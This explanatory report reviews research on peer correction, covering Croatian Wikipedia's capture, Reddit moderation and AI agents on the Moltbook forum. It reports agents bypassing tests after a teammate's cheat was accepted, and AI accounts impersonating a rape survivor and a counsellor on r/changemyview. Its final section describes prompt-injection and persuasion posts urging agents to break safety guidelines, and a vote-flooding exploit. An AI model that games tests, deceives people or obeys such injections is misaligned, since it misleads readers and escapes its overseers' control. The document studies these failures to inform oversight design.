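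Each language edition of Wikipedia chooses its own administrators and writes most of its own rules. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and used it to spread far-right bias and disinformation. Between 2017 and 2020, its article on Jasenovac, a camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustaša regime during the Second World War, described the site as a "collection and labor camp". The English, German, French and Spanish editions correctly described it as a concentration and extermination camp.

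In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, published an outside expert's assessment of the case. The assessment described a "project capture", in which an organised group with a shared ideology had taken over the edition's institutions. The group deflected complaints by discrediting and bullying the people who made them.

For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed 15 people, including editors from the Croatian and Serbian editions, to find out how this happened. For a time, one member of the group was practically the only active bureaucrat, a volunteer who can appoint administrators. The group made decisions in private chats and presented them to everyone else as settled. It also used fake accounts to rig administrator elections.

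Wikipedia normally relies on checkusers, volunteers who can see the internet addresses behind accounts, to detect fake ones. The group installed two friends as checkusers, and one later fabricated data. The administrators could therefore break the rules with no local check on them.

Other editors noticed the bias and objected. An administrator blocked one of them for pointing it out, citing a rule against hate speech. Another editor said administrators repeatedly deleted contributions on LGBT subjects over technicalities of language or style. The administrators were colluding and could block anyone who objected, so encouraging more people to speak up would have done little good.

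The correction came from outside the Croatian edition. Editors had complained since about 2007, and Croatian and international news stories had appeared since 2010. In November 2020, the group's leading administrator was banned from all Wikimedia projects after a public discussion among volunteers from across those projects. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), a report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, says the participants found that the administrators had inserted disinformation and used fake accounts. Volunteers also removed many of the other administrators from their positions.

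The Foundation began planning its assessment only while the discussion was under way, so the assessment did not end the capture. The assessment criticised Wikipedia's global procedures for failing to resolve the problem and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. By then, volunteers were rewriting articles and some of the editors who had left were coming back. An outside check eventually worked, but readers had been seeing the distorted articles for about a decade.

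### Why the Serbian edition held out

The Serbian Wikipedia would have been an equally attractive target for nationalists, but it largely escaped capture. Its founders made anyone who edited for a month an administrator, and let anyone who stayed for two months appoint other administrators. It also had rules for removing administrators and required voters in administrator elections to have been active for some time, which made fake accounts less useful. A local Wikimedia organisation brought in more people and outside scrutiny.

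Kharazian and colleagues argue that giving newcomers so much power so quickly worked in the Serbian edition because it combined openness with formal limits on what administrators could do. The Serbian edition was also larger, averaging 318 active editors a month since 2016 compared with 181 in the Croatian one, although the capture itself drove some Croatian editors away. A comparison of two editions can't separate these causes. Editors have reported similar abuses of power in other language editions, including Azerbaijani, Chechen and Hindi.

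Serbian editors also thought it helped that they had about as many liberals as right-wingers. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) tested a similar idea on a much larger scale in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*. They estimated the politics of more than 600,000 contributors from how often they edited liberal or conservative articles, then compared the quality of 232,000 pages with the range of political views among their editors (University of Chicago, *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*). Articles on politics, social issues and science tended to be better when their editors were more politically mixed.

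This is probably because mixed groups had longer arguments on the talk pages and had to consider more points of view. James Evans, one of the researchers, said that this works because editors can appeal to shared guidelines, and that a community without such rules could become toxic. Two people who disagree about politics may still agree that a claim needs a reliable source, which gives them a way to settle the argument.

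The study shows a correlation. Editors chose which articles to work on, and important subjects may attract both a wider range of people and more careful work. Shi and colleagues used software to estimate the articles' quality, but well-organised, well-referenced articles can still contain false or harmful claims. A person's edits are also only a rough guide to their politics, since conservatives may edit liberal articles to dispute them.

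The result is a reason to test agent reviewers that look for different problems and must support their objections from the same written rules. People who really disagree notice different omissions. Giving copies of one model opposing political roles might not have the same effect, because the copies may still miss the same things whatever role they play.

### Reversible edits and a public history

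Wikipedia can let anyone edit because almost every edit can be undone and the software records who made it. Being able to undo edits limits how long mistakes last. The record lets people who were absent check what happened and, once they have found one bad edit, look through its author's other edits.

Neither condition can undo the hundreds of millions of views that damaged pages received before they were repaired, and some hoaxes spread to books. A novel named a character after "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal god, and at least one non-fiction book listed the god as real. For agents, a change to a draft or shared code is usually as easy to reverse as a Wikipedia edit, but sending an email with someone's Social Security number is not. Peers can review easily reversed actions afterwards, but they need to be able to stop ones that are hard to reverse before they happen.

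In the Croatian case, the administrators could delete text and block the editors who wrote it, but because the articles were public, outsiders could still read them and compare them with those in other languages. Only checkusers could see the technical data about fake accounts, and one of them fabricated that evidence. A log would have the same weakness if the agents under review could edit it or if only their allies could read it.

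Full publicity also has a drawback, because agents may copy rejected work that they can still read, as they did in Vaid's experiments. Wikipedia normally leaves reverted text in an article's history, where few readers look, but administrators can hide versions that contain, for example, private information or serious libel. An operator could similarly keep a complete log for people and outside auditors while hiding rejected work from the other agents.

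## How Reddit's users and volunteer moderators enforce rules

Reddit has more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits (Pringle, 2026, *Reddit's share price has taken a battering this year*). Unpaid volunteers moderate each one and write most of its rules. When a moderator removes a comment, other users see only a placeholder, but the moderators can still read the original. Reddit is the closest human counterpart to Moltbook, the social network for agents, and researchers have compared matched discussions on the two.

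Ordinary Reddit users can object to what somebody else has posted but, unlike Wikipedia editors, can't undo it. Only moderators, the company or their software can remove it. Reddit therefore offers some evidence about what objections from peers achieve by themselves and what requires authority. Most of the research counts what moderators judge to be broken rules, and some of it measures hate speech.

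### From a downvote to a ban

| Who acts | What they can do | What happens to the post |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Vote it up or down, reply, or report it | A low score makes it less visible, and a report puts it in front of the moderators |
| AutoModerator | Match it against patterns the moderators have chosen | The program flags or removes it |
| Moderators | Remove it, or ban its author from the subreddit | It disappears from the discussion |
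| Company staff and software | Remove it, suspend its author, or restrict or ban the whole subreddit | It disappears, sometimes along with the community |

AutoModerator does roughly what ClueBot NG does on Wikipedia, except that each subreddit's moderators write its instructions. It usually looks for specific words, phrases or patterns, as Horne (2026) explains in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*. A rule against a slur will catch a comment that quotes the slur to complain about it, but miss an insult in polite words. In August 2026 Reddit announced a wider release of Rules Hub, in which a language model judges whether a post breaks the intent of a rule. Moderators in more than 700 communities had tested it. Each community's moderators decide whether the model may remove posts or only flag them for human review.

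The company mostly enforces its sitewide rules. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, filed with California in 2024, describes a typical sequence of a warning, a three-day suspension, a seven-day suspension and a permanent ban. Reddit can also quarantine a subreddit, which makes it harder to find by accident. Moderators have to enforce the sitewide rules as well as their own.

Moderators removed more than 52% of the posts and comments taken down in the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). The company's staff and software removed the rest. Reddit counts AutoModerator's removals as the moderators' own, so people individually decided far fewer than half of all removals. The figures don't include users' votes and reports, although many removals presumably started with a report.

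Outsiders can demand removals too. Van der Sar reports in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that copyright holders asked Reddit to take down 465,803 items in the first half of 2026, and that it removed a little over half of them. Reddit rejected 30% of the notices outright. Someone still has to judge objections, because even a legal demand can be wrong.

### Posting the rules in r/science

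An experiment in Reddit's r/science tested the effect of showing people the rules before they write. In 2016 the subreddit had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators, who were removing roughly half of newcomers' comments. Some moderators worried that a stern notice would frighten people away or provoke the behaviour it prohibited.

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019) describes how Matias and the moderators tested this over 29 days. Software placed a notice at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The notice welcomed readers and warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice. It also said that the subreddit had 1,200 moderators. The moderators altered the page's code to hide the notice from themselves, since knowing which discussions carried it might have made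 them stricter or more lenient.

The experiment covered 2,190 discussions of journal articles, with 62,457 comments, 18,264 of them from newcomers. A newcomer's comment counted as compliant if the moderators left it up. Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of being compliant, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, and the notice raised that chance by about 8 percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average.

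The two effects change the number of removals in opposite directions. Suppose a discussion would have attracted 100 comments from newcomers without the notice, and moderators would have removed about 48 of them. With the notice it attracts 170, of which about 61% comply, leaving roughly 67 to remove. The discussion has about twice as many acceptable comments as before, but the moderators have more work. Matias also notes that the number of removed comments may have risen.

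The notice may have changed how newcomers behaved or which newcomers chose to comment, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two. All removed comments were also counted alike, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from less abuse and how much from fewer jokes. The notice mentioned both the rules and the people enforcing them, so newcomers may have complied because they learned what was expected or because they expected somebody to check.

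A different experiment gives some reason to think that enforcement mattered. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of seven kinds of short message as they entered a simulated newsfeed. These included reminders of what others do, what others approve of, and how the person's own reputation might suffer. None of the messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. No moderators enforced these messages, but the comparison is loose because people were also reacting to posts in a simulation rather than writing their own in a real community.

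For agents, posting the rules would mean putting them in the prompt, which most operators already do. Vaid's agents had read a rule against bypassing tests, but many broke it after the software accepted a teammate's cheat. In r/science, by contrast, the moderators' decisions were consistent with the notice.

### What people do after a removal

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts to find out whether explaining why a post was removed improves the user's later behaviour. Users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from people had no clear advantage over those from bots. Moderators may be more likely to explain the rules to users who seem sincere, so some of these users might have improved anyway.

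Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about bots in a larger study, *Who, Why, and How*. They collected 11.8 million removal explanations from 2021 to 2025, covering 9.3 million users. About 10.2 million came from bots, and the rest came from moderators' personal accounts or from a shared account used on behalf of a subreddit's whole moderating team.

The study estimated two probabilities for each user. The first was the probability that the user had gone quiet, based on this quantity:

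x = ln[posts after / (posts before + 1)]

The 1 stands for the removed post itself. The probability passes one half when x falls below −1.846, which means posting less than about a sixth as much as before. A user with 20 posts, counting the removed one, would have to drop to three or fewer. The second was the probability that the user was resisting, which passes one half when moderators step in again on more than half of the user's later activity. Zhou and colleagues then defined compliance as doing neither:

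compliance = (1 − chance of going quiet) × (1 − chance of resisting)

Compliance was highest after a message from a bot, and users were most likely to become inactive after one from a team account. This may be because people take a bot's message less personally, or because bots handle simpler cases that are quick to fix, such as a missing tag in a title. Zhou and colleagues also compared responses across types of violation, but users who receive a bot's message may still differ from those a person chose to message.

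Explaining at length and addressing the person directly were associated with less resistance in routine cases, but could backfire when the content was harmful or illegal. Appeals to other people's welfare seemed to work better in those serious cases. These findings are tentative because only 33 of the 480 combinations the researchers tested remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

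By this definition, a user complies by continuing to post without repeated trouble, even if they disagree with the rule or never read the message. Neither study looked for fuller repair, such as an apology or a corrected claim. Agents that just try again with different wording would also score well.

### Replies and votes without removal

Removing a post hides it from later readers and lets its author know that something was wrong and that more penalties may follow. A critical reply from another user only lets the author know that something was wrong, and the post stays visible. Replies can also draw readers to an argument they would otherwise have scrolled past. The studies of removal explanations can't isolate the effect of criticism, because everyone in them had also had a post removed.

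The Twitter experiments described earlier are better evidence about the effects of replies, because the strangers who wrote the replies had no power to remove anything. The replies' effects on racist abuse were small or depended on who wrote them, and polite corrections of false news made some behaviour worse. Replies on Reddit probably don't work much better, although they can appeal to a subreddit's shared rules, which Twitter mostly lacks.

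Votes are a weaker objection, since they don't say what is wrong. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied four news sites where readers voted on comments. People whose comments received bad ratings later wrote more comments, and worse ones. A downvote can still protect readers by making a comment less visible, but it seems a poor way to teach the comment's author.

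Voters also influence each other. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a social news site a false upvote or downvote as soon as they appeared. One false upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average, so a few early votes can help someone promote bad content on such a site. Later readers cancelled out false downvotes, so unfair attacks on good content tend not to last.

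Ordinary users can have a substantial effect when they bring evidence. Matias ran another experiment on r/worldnews, published in 2023 as *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*. A notice encouraged readers to check the facts in some of 1,104 discussions of articles from unreliable sources. Readers checked more, the articles' scores fell, and, without anyone having to remove the articles, Reddit's ranking software moved them down by as much as 25 places on average, enough to take one off the front page. However, only moderators could authorise the notice, so the experiment shows what peers can do when someone in charge asks them to.

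### When the community's own rules are the problem

All of these layers enforce whatever a community values. In r/fatpeoplehate, which existed to mock fat people, the rules prohibited sympathy for them. Users upvoted the cruelty, and moderators banned people who objected to it. Peer correction worked well at enforcing a harmful norm, so more reports or stricter moderators would have made things worse for the objectors.

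In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2018) examined 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits over ten months. They trained one classifier per subreddit to predict what its moderators would remove, then ran comments through all 100. They counted a comment as breaking a norm shared across most of Reddit if most of the classifiers would have removed it. Racist and homophobic abuse and personal attacks fell into this group. Other norms held only in clusters of similar subreddits, or in a single one. For example, r/science removes jokes that another subreddit may welcome.

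The method can only find norms that moderators enforce. Moderators across one hundred subreddits can all overlook the same kind of harm, just as nine AI judges can. If they all left up dangerous medical advice written in a confident, friendly tone, for example, none of the classifiers would learn to flag it.

When a community's norms are harmful, the correction has to come from outside it. In 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown, a racist subreddit. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) compared their members with similar users of other subreddits. More members than expected stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, and the subreddits they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

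The researchers counted words typical of the two banned communities, so they would have missed new code words. Some of the people who left probably continued elsewhere, which helps Reddit's readers but not the people being abused. Still, the drop among those who stayed is large. The ban took away an audience that rewarded hatred and left these users in communities whose moderators would remove it. Warning them one at a time inside r/fatpeoplehate could hardly have achieved that.

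Reddit repeated the approach on a larger scale in 2020. It banned nearly 7,000 subreddits and reported 18% fewer users posting hateful content, according to The Verge's *Reddit reports 18 percent reduction in hateful content*. Reddit's figure has no comparison group. It also counts users across the site, not only members of the banned communities, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

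Moderators can also enforce reasonable rules unfairly. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, found that moderators were more likely to remove comments from users whose politics opposed their own. People who argue with a hostile crowd may break more rules, which could explain some of the gap. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) concluded that human moderators' removals were generally fair, but it covered users with disposable accounts rather than political opponents, so its finding doesn't rule out political bias.

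When a Reddit moderator removes a comment, other users see a placeholder or nothing, so they can't judge whether the removal was biased. An outsider would need the moderators' log to check. The editors who finally exposed the Croatian Wikipedia's administrators, by contrast, could read the articles and compare them with versions in other languages.

### Unpaid work and disagreement

Volunteer moderators have limited time. Pringle found that subreddits advertise for new moderators on a dedicated page, often asking for about three hours a day. Li, Hecht and Chancellor used logs to estimate that moderators across Reddit work at least 466 hours a day in total. At $20 an hour, that work is worth $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of Reddit's revenue in 2019, according to *The Gray Area* (2026). The estimate is a minimum because the logs don't record some of the work moderators do, such as arguing about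 what a rule means.

Paying moderators might not solve the problem. Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, told Pringle that they would like to earn money but value being able to set their own rules. A paid moderator would answer to the company. That might have helped in r/fatpeoplehate, but elsewhere it would replace people who know their community with people following a general policy.

Moderators also disagree with each other. *The Gray Area* examined 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 subreddits and found that moderators disputed about one case in seven. Nearly half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision. Many depended on what the poster intended, as with trolling, where the same words can be sincere or meant to provoke. Language models struggled with these cases too, so Rules Hub, whose purpose is to judge the intent of a rule, may have the same difficulty.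 A model allowed to remove such posts, rather than only flag them for people to review, would be deciding cases on which experienced moderators disagree.

### Machine-written accounts in r/changemyview

In r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone who changes the poster's mind receives a mark called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there to test how persuasive they were, although the subreddit's rules required people to disclose machine-written comments. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and earned more than 100 deltas. Some claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. Others used personal details, such as age and politics, that a model had guessed from the poster's earlier posts.

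Users and moderators failed to expose the accounts during the experiment, which lasted about four months. The moderators learned of it from the researchers in March 2025 and told users in late April. The researchers' draft reported that no user had suggested that AI might have written the comments.

It is hard to know how many people had suspected something. The subreddit's rules told users to message the moderators if they suspected someone of using AI, and not to make the accusation publicly. This is sensible for a debating forum, where such accusations are an easy way to avoid an argument, but it also kept one user's suspicion from reaching others who might have shared it. A real counsellor could have written the same words, so even a suspicious reader would have needed information about the accounts to find out who was really writing.

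By then many subreddits were trying to regulate machine-written posts. In *AI Rules?* (2025), Lloyd and colleagues collected the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits and found that the number with a rule about AI had more than doubled in about a year, although such rules were still uncommon. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2025), whose title quotes one of them. The moderators enforced the rules mostly by relying on their own sense of what machine writing looks like, and they found the work slow.

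The problem grew in 2026, when companies began planting posts on Reddit so that chatbots would repeat them as genuine opinion. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI* describes how the moderators of one subreddit about health experiments changed their policy because of coordinated marketing. Such marketing is closer to harmful content than most of what moderators remove, because readers might try a poorly regulated treatment recommended by a supposed fellow patient. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, acknowledged in June that automated content had become harder to tell from human writing, according to PPC Land's *reddit at 21 huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily*.

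Reddit's own defences rely less on reading the text. Its software looks at how an account behaves from its creation and searches for groups of accounts that act together. An individual user or moderator can't see most of these signals. The Wikipedia hoax classifier had a similar advantage over people who saw only the finished article. In the first quarter of 2026, Reddit's software caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, and users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier, The Star reports. It also removed nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

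Some marketers get around Reddit's volunteer moderators by moderating their own subreddits. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company helps brands get into chatbots' answers, told Bloomberg, in an article republished by The Star, that some customers had succeeded by creating subreddits on their own niche topics. The advertiser writes the subreddit's rules and decides which objections stay up, so only Reddit itself can intervene. When Reddit removes the posts, Ahmed's response is to keep publishing new ones at regular intervals so that chatbots always have something to cite.

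## What agents did on a forum of their own

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, is one of the largest public records of agents replying to each other outside a laboratory, although people have also posed as agents there or told their agents what to post. Researchers have used it to study whether agents warn each other about risky advice and whether they return to answer criticism from other agents. These studies mostly measured the wording and structure of discussions, which are only indirect evidence about harmful content.

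### How Moltbook works

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum that looks much like Reddit, on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts, and people are only supposed to read. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents. The owner writes a file describing the agent's personality, and the software wakes the agent at intervals to look at the forum and decide whether to post.

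De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook. Meta bought the site in March 2026 and hired its two founders, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). Moltbook is still running, but most of the research covers its first few weeks and may not describe the site as it is now.

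Moltbook started with much less moderation than Reddit. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) describes it as having no central moderation or human oversight. But the operators have intervened at least once. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments before the intervention and 0.5% after it.

### How much of it people wrote

In its first days, Moltbook left its database unsecured, and anyone who found it could post as any agent. The database showed that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people. The site went offline for about 44 hours, and every owner then had to log their agents in again.

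Ning Li tried to separate the agents acting on their own from those that people were prompting. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas one that a person prompts may post at any time. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified the 15.3% of agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear.

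The test probably misses many autonomous agents. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its ratio will be about √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes. A long interruption can also make a regular agent look human-influenced. Ten gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours, the length of the shutdown, give a ratio of 1.5.

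The shutdown allowed a partial check. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, as one would expect if people were watching them closely. But an owner who quickly logs an agent back in may not be telling it what to write.

The evidence is better for the posts that made Moltbook famous. Li traced six viral phenomena, including an invented religion and manifestos against humanity, and found that none started with a clearly autonomous agent. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people staged one widely shared post in which an agent seemed to urge others to develop a secret language.

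A warning on Moltbook may therefore be one person's reply to another. The site can show what happens on a forum used by agents and their owners, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how often agents would correct each other unprompted.

### Warnings under posts that give instructions

Manik and Wang examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from Moltbook's early days to see whether agents are more likely to caution each other about posts that give instructions. They treated all the text as written by autonomous agents.

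They scored each post by dividing the number of cue words it contained by its total number of words. The cues included "do", "use", "run", "should", "must" and "how to". Any post with a score above zero counted as "action-inducing", and 7,173 posts (18.4%) met that threshold. They then sorted the comments by keyword. A comment with a phrase such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this" counted as norm enforcement, and one with a phrase such as "good idea" counted as endorsement.

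Most comments neither enforced norms nor expressed endorsement. Replies to action-inducing posts were more likely to enforce norms than replies to other posts, and slightly less likely to express endorsement. Manik and Wang call this "selective social regulation" and describe the difference as significant, but they show it only in a chart, without a significance test.

The score doesn't measure risk. A post that tells agents to run an unknown program counts as action-inducing, but so does one that says "I use this forum to think". The keywords for replies have a similar problem, since "this isn't risky" contains "risky". A post's subject could also produce the whole pattern. If an agent writes that others should never share their passwords, the post contains "should", and a reply that agrees may well contain "unsafe". The method would record this as a risky instruction followed by a correction,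 although the post was good advice and nobody objected to it.

Even if every cautionary reply was a real warning, few posts could have received one. The data had only one comment for every seven posts, so at least 85% of posts had none. Manik and Wang also point out that they could not tell whether any agent followed the instructions, so there's no way to know whether a warning stopped anyone.

The result makes it plausible that some agents object in public even when no reviewer is assigned. It gives little evidence of how often their objections are right, or of what the post's author does next.

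### Challenged authors who never returned

In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied what authors on Moltbook and Reddit do after someone challenges them. They compared five submolts with similar subreddits. For example, they compared the two sites' philosophy communities, and Moltbook's "builds" with r/buildapc, where people discuss building computers. The Moltbook data covered the site's first three weeks. The Reddit comments came from 2018 to 2021, before language models could have written many of them.

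Software searched for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong" to find challenges, which are replies that dispute a comment's accuracy, evidence, meaning or appropriateness. It then searched the rest of the exchange for phrases such as "to clarify" and "fair point" to find repair, in which the challenged author clarifies, corrects, apologises or provides evidence. Because such phrases miss many real repairs, GPT-5.4 also read all 1,005 Moltbook episodes and 500 from Reddit and judged whether anyone had made a substantive repair.

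The strictest measure was a complete correction loop, which required that the challenged author return, that the exchange continue for at least two comments after the challenge, and that GPT-5.4 judge the author to have made a substantive repair.

| Measure | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that anyone answers | 58.8% | 1.8% |
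| Challenges after which the author returns | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges followed by a substantive repair | 47.4% | 2.4% |
| Challenges that lead to a complete loop | 34.4% | 0.4% (4 of 1,005) |

Substantive repair was far less common on Moltbook than on Reddit in all five pairs of communities. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stricter judge than GPT-5.4, also found a large gap, with substantive repair in 22.2% of the Reddit episodes and 1.5% of the Moltbook ones.

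However, the software was much worse at recognising challenges on Moltbook than on Reddit. GPT-5.4 checked 50 supposed challenges from each site and confirmed 66% of those from Reddit but only 22% of those from Moltbook. If that sample is typical, nearly 800 of the 1,005 Moltbook episodes contained no challenge for the author to answer.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent praised an argument about values and intelligence, and another replied that the argument "implies three things for ethical AI development", the first of which was to stop trying to compress values into rules. The reply reads like an elaboration of the argument, so the first agent had no obvious reason to respond, but Zhang, Chu and colleagues present it as a challenge that went unanswered. The software may have flagged the reply because "stop" and "rule" are both on its list of cues.

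A generous correction is to assume that every response followed a real challenge and divide each site's rates by its share of confirmed challenges. The share of challenges that anyone answers then rises to 89.2% on Reddit and 8.4% on Moltbook, reducing Reddit's lead from about 33 times to about 11 times. The share of authors who return becomes roughly 62% on Reddit and 5.5% on Moltbook. These figures are rough because they depend on only 50 items per site, but the error would have to be very large to close the gap.

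Moltbook was also very new, so the researchers repeated the comparison with each subreddit's first six months. Challenged authors still returned 39.6% of the time. Six months is much longer than Moltbook's three weeks, and those subreddits opened on a site that already had experienced users. Still, people seem to have answered challenges from early on, so Moltbook's age probably isn't the main reason its agents didn't.

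### A failure of conversation more than of correction

Agents on Moltbook rarely return to a discussion, whether or not anyone has challenged them. On Reddit, people came back after 43.5% of challenges and after 37.4% of other replies at a similar depth in the same discussion. Challenges therefore made people somewhat more likely to return, but most of the difference between Reddit and Moltbook comes from people's general habit of continuing a conversation.

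The study also left out many possible warnings because it counted challenges only in replies to other comments, and about 94% of Moltbook's comments respond directly to a post. It would not have counted an agent's "don't run this" directly under a dangerous post, or an apology from the post's author. The 1.2% therefore describes arguments between commenters better than it describes the kind of warning that Manik and Wang looked for.

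Some of the few agents that returned after being challenged responded properly. Among 100 Moltbook episodes that the researchers chose with a stricter list of cues, only nine had a comment after the challenge, and the challenged agent came back in eight of them. GPT-5.4 labeled five of the nine as containing a substantive repair. In one episode, the agent partly conceded and restated its claim. In another, the agent made a joke and changed the subject.

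Zhang, Chu and colleagues conclude that the agents can write corrections but don't come back to write them. That interpretation is reasonable, but nine episodes are very few, and the agents that returned may have been the ones whose owners were watching and told them to reply.

In terms of the four steps of correction, agents on Moltbook sometimes object, but the author rarely comes back to hear the objection.

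### What happens when an agent can see the criticism

The same researchers then tested whether models would repair their claims under better conditions. They wrote five claims and a challenge to each, and had four models reply as the author of the claim, in ten personas. They varied whether the model could read the challenge, whether a message notified it that someone had replied, and whether the prompt allowed for a longer exchange. They sampled repeatedly at three levels of randomness and collected 48,000 replies in total.

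The table shows the percentage of replies that contained a repair phrase, at the middle level of randomness.

| Model | Challenge visible | Challenge hidden | Notified | Not notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0 | 7.7 | 25.9 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 11.1 | 29.2 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5 | 32.1 | 62.4 | 36.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52.9 | 41.6 | 56.2 | 38.2 |

Being able to read the challenge helped every model and mattered most for three of the four. A notification helped Qwen and gpt-oss a good deal and GPT-5.4 a little, but slightly reduced repair phrases from Llama. Allowing a longer exchange made little difference.

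To test whether models use conciliatory repair phrases more often simply because they have more text to respond to, the researchers replaced the challenge with a comment of the same length on the same topic that did not disagree. GPT-5.4 then used a repair phrase in 7.3% of its replies, compared with 7.8% when it saw no text and 40.9% when it saw the real challenge. It was therefore responding to the disagreement. (Reddit's 40.9% return rate is a different measure, and the match is a coincidence.)

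A model can't answer criticism it hasn't read. The experiment shows that models that would look incapable of correction on a badly designed forum will often respond once the software presents the criticism to them. The people who build the forum and the agents decide whether the software does this, so an operator can change it without training a new model.

The experiment doesn't show how much of Moltbook's failure this would fix. The researchers had the model write a reply in every trial, but an agent on Moltbook first has to return to the discussion, and nearly all of them fail to. Ning Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came from discovering new posts, rather than from mentions, direct messages or popular content. Agents that mostly look for new posts may seldom reread their old discussions, in which case they wouldn't see a challenge there even though it is public.

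The operators could settle this with a field experiment. They could show a random half of the agents any replies to their earlier comments each time those agents wake, and compare how often the two groups return. Zhang, Chu and colleagues also say that separating the platform's effect from the model's would require running the same models on a forum with discussions like Reddit's.

It's also unclear how many of the replies in the experiment were real repairs. Even when gpt-oss-20B could not read the challenge, it used a repair phrase about 42% of the time. The list of repair phrases included "thanks for" and "I agree", so a reply could count as a repair just by being polite. The difference between the visible and hidden conditions is more informative than either figure alone, but an agent that can read the challenge can also write "fair point" without changing its claim.

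The researchers also did not test whether models concede only to correct challenges. The conformity experiments suggest that many would also concede to incorrect ones. Showing agents every criticism could therefore let an attacker talk them out of a correct warning, unless the agents check the evidence before conceding.

The comparison with Reddit did not measure harm either. The researchers suggest that harmful claims may last longer on a forum where challenged authors rarely return, but testing this would require Moltbook posts labelled for harm. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists a collection of about 44,000 posts from January 2026 with toxicity labels. This could be a starting point, although toxic language is only one kind of harmful content.

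### Popular posts that tried to manipulate agents

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, looked more directly at potentially harmful posts. They analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from Moltbook's first nine days and used text patterns to find attempts to manipulate other agents.

Some of these were prompt injections, text written to make any agent that reads it follow the writer's commands. Others relied on persuasion. One post, "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", used the language of liberation to encourage agents to question and break their safety guidelines. It received 3,457 comments and a score of 719,000.

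Posts that the software classified as attacks had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts. The widely repeated claim that such posts got six times as much engagement is based on these scores. They received only about twice as many comments, 8.0 per post compared with 3.8.

The scores are poor evidence that agents approved of the attacks. The highest-scoring post had about 731,000 points, but only 27,269 agents appear in the data. Either many other accounts voted, or somebody voted repeatedly. Repeated voting was possible because another agent had described a flaw in the voting system and published code that sent 50 votes at once. A few inflated posts can also distort an average. For example, one post with 731,000 points would raise the average of 5,000 posts by about 146.

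The comments are also suspect. The accounts behind three of the four highest-scoring posts wrote about 65,000 comments in nine days, nearly a fifth of the total. About half of all comments on the site were exact copies of a template.

A fake score can still do harm by putting a manipulative post where more agents will read it. With so little moderation in those weeks, readers mostly had to rely on other agents' replies.

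About 7.5% of responses to attacks were defensive, meaning that they warned others or reported the post. Another 4.9% went along with the attack, 17.0% discussed it as philosophy, and most of the rest were neutral. Zhang, Mei and colleagues argue that training that makes models thoughtful also makes them treat an attack as an interesting idea.

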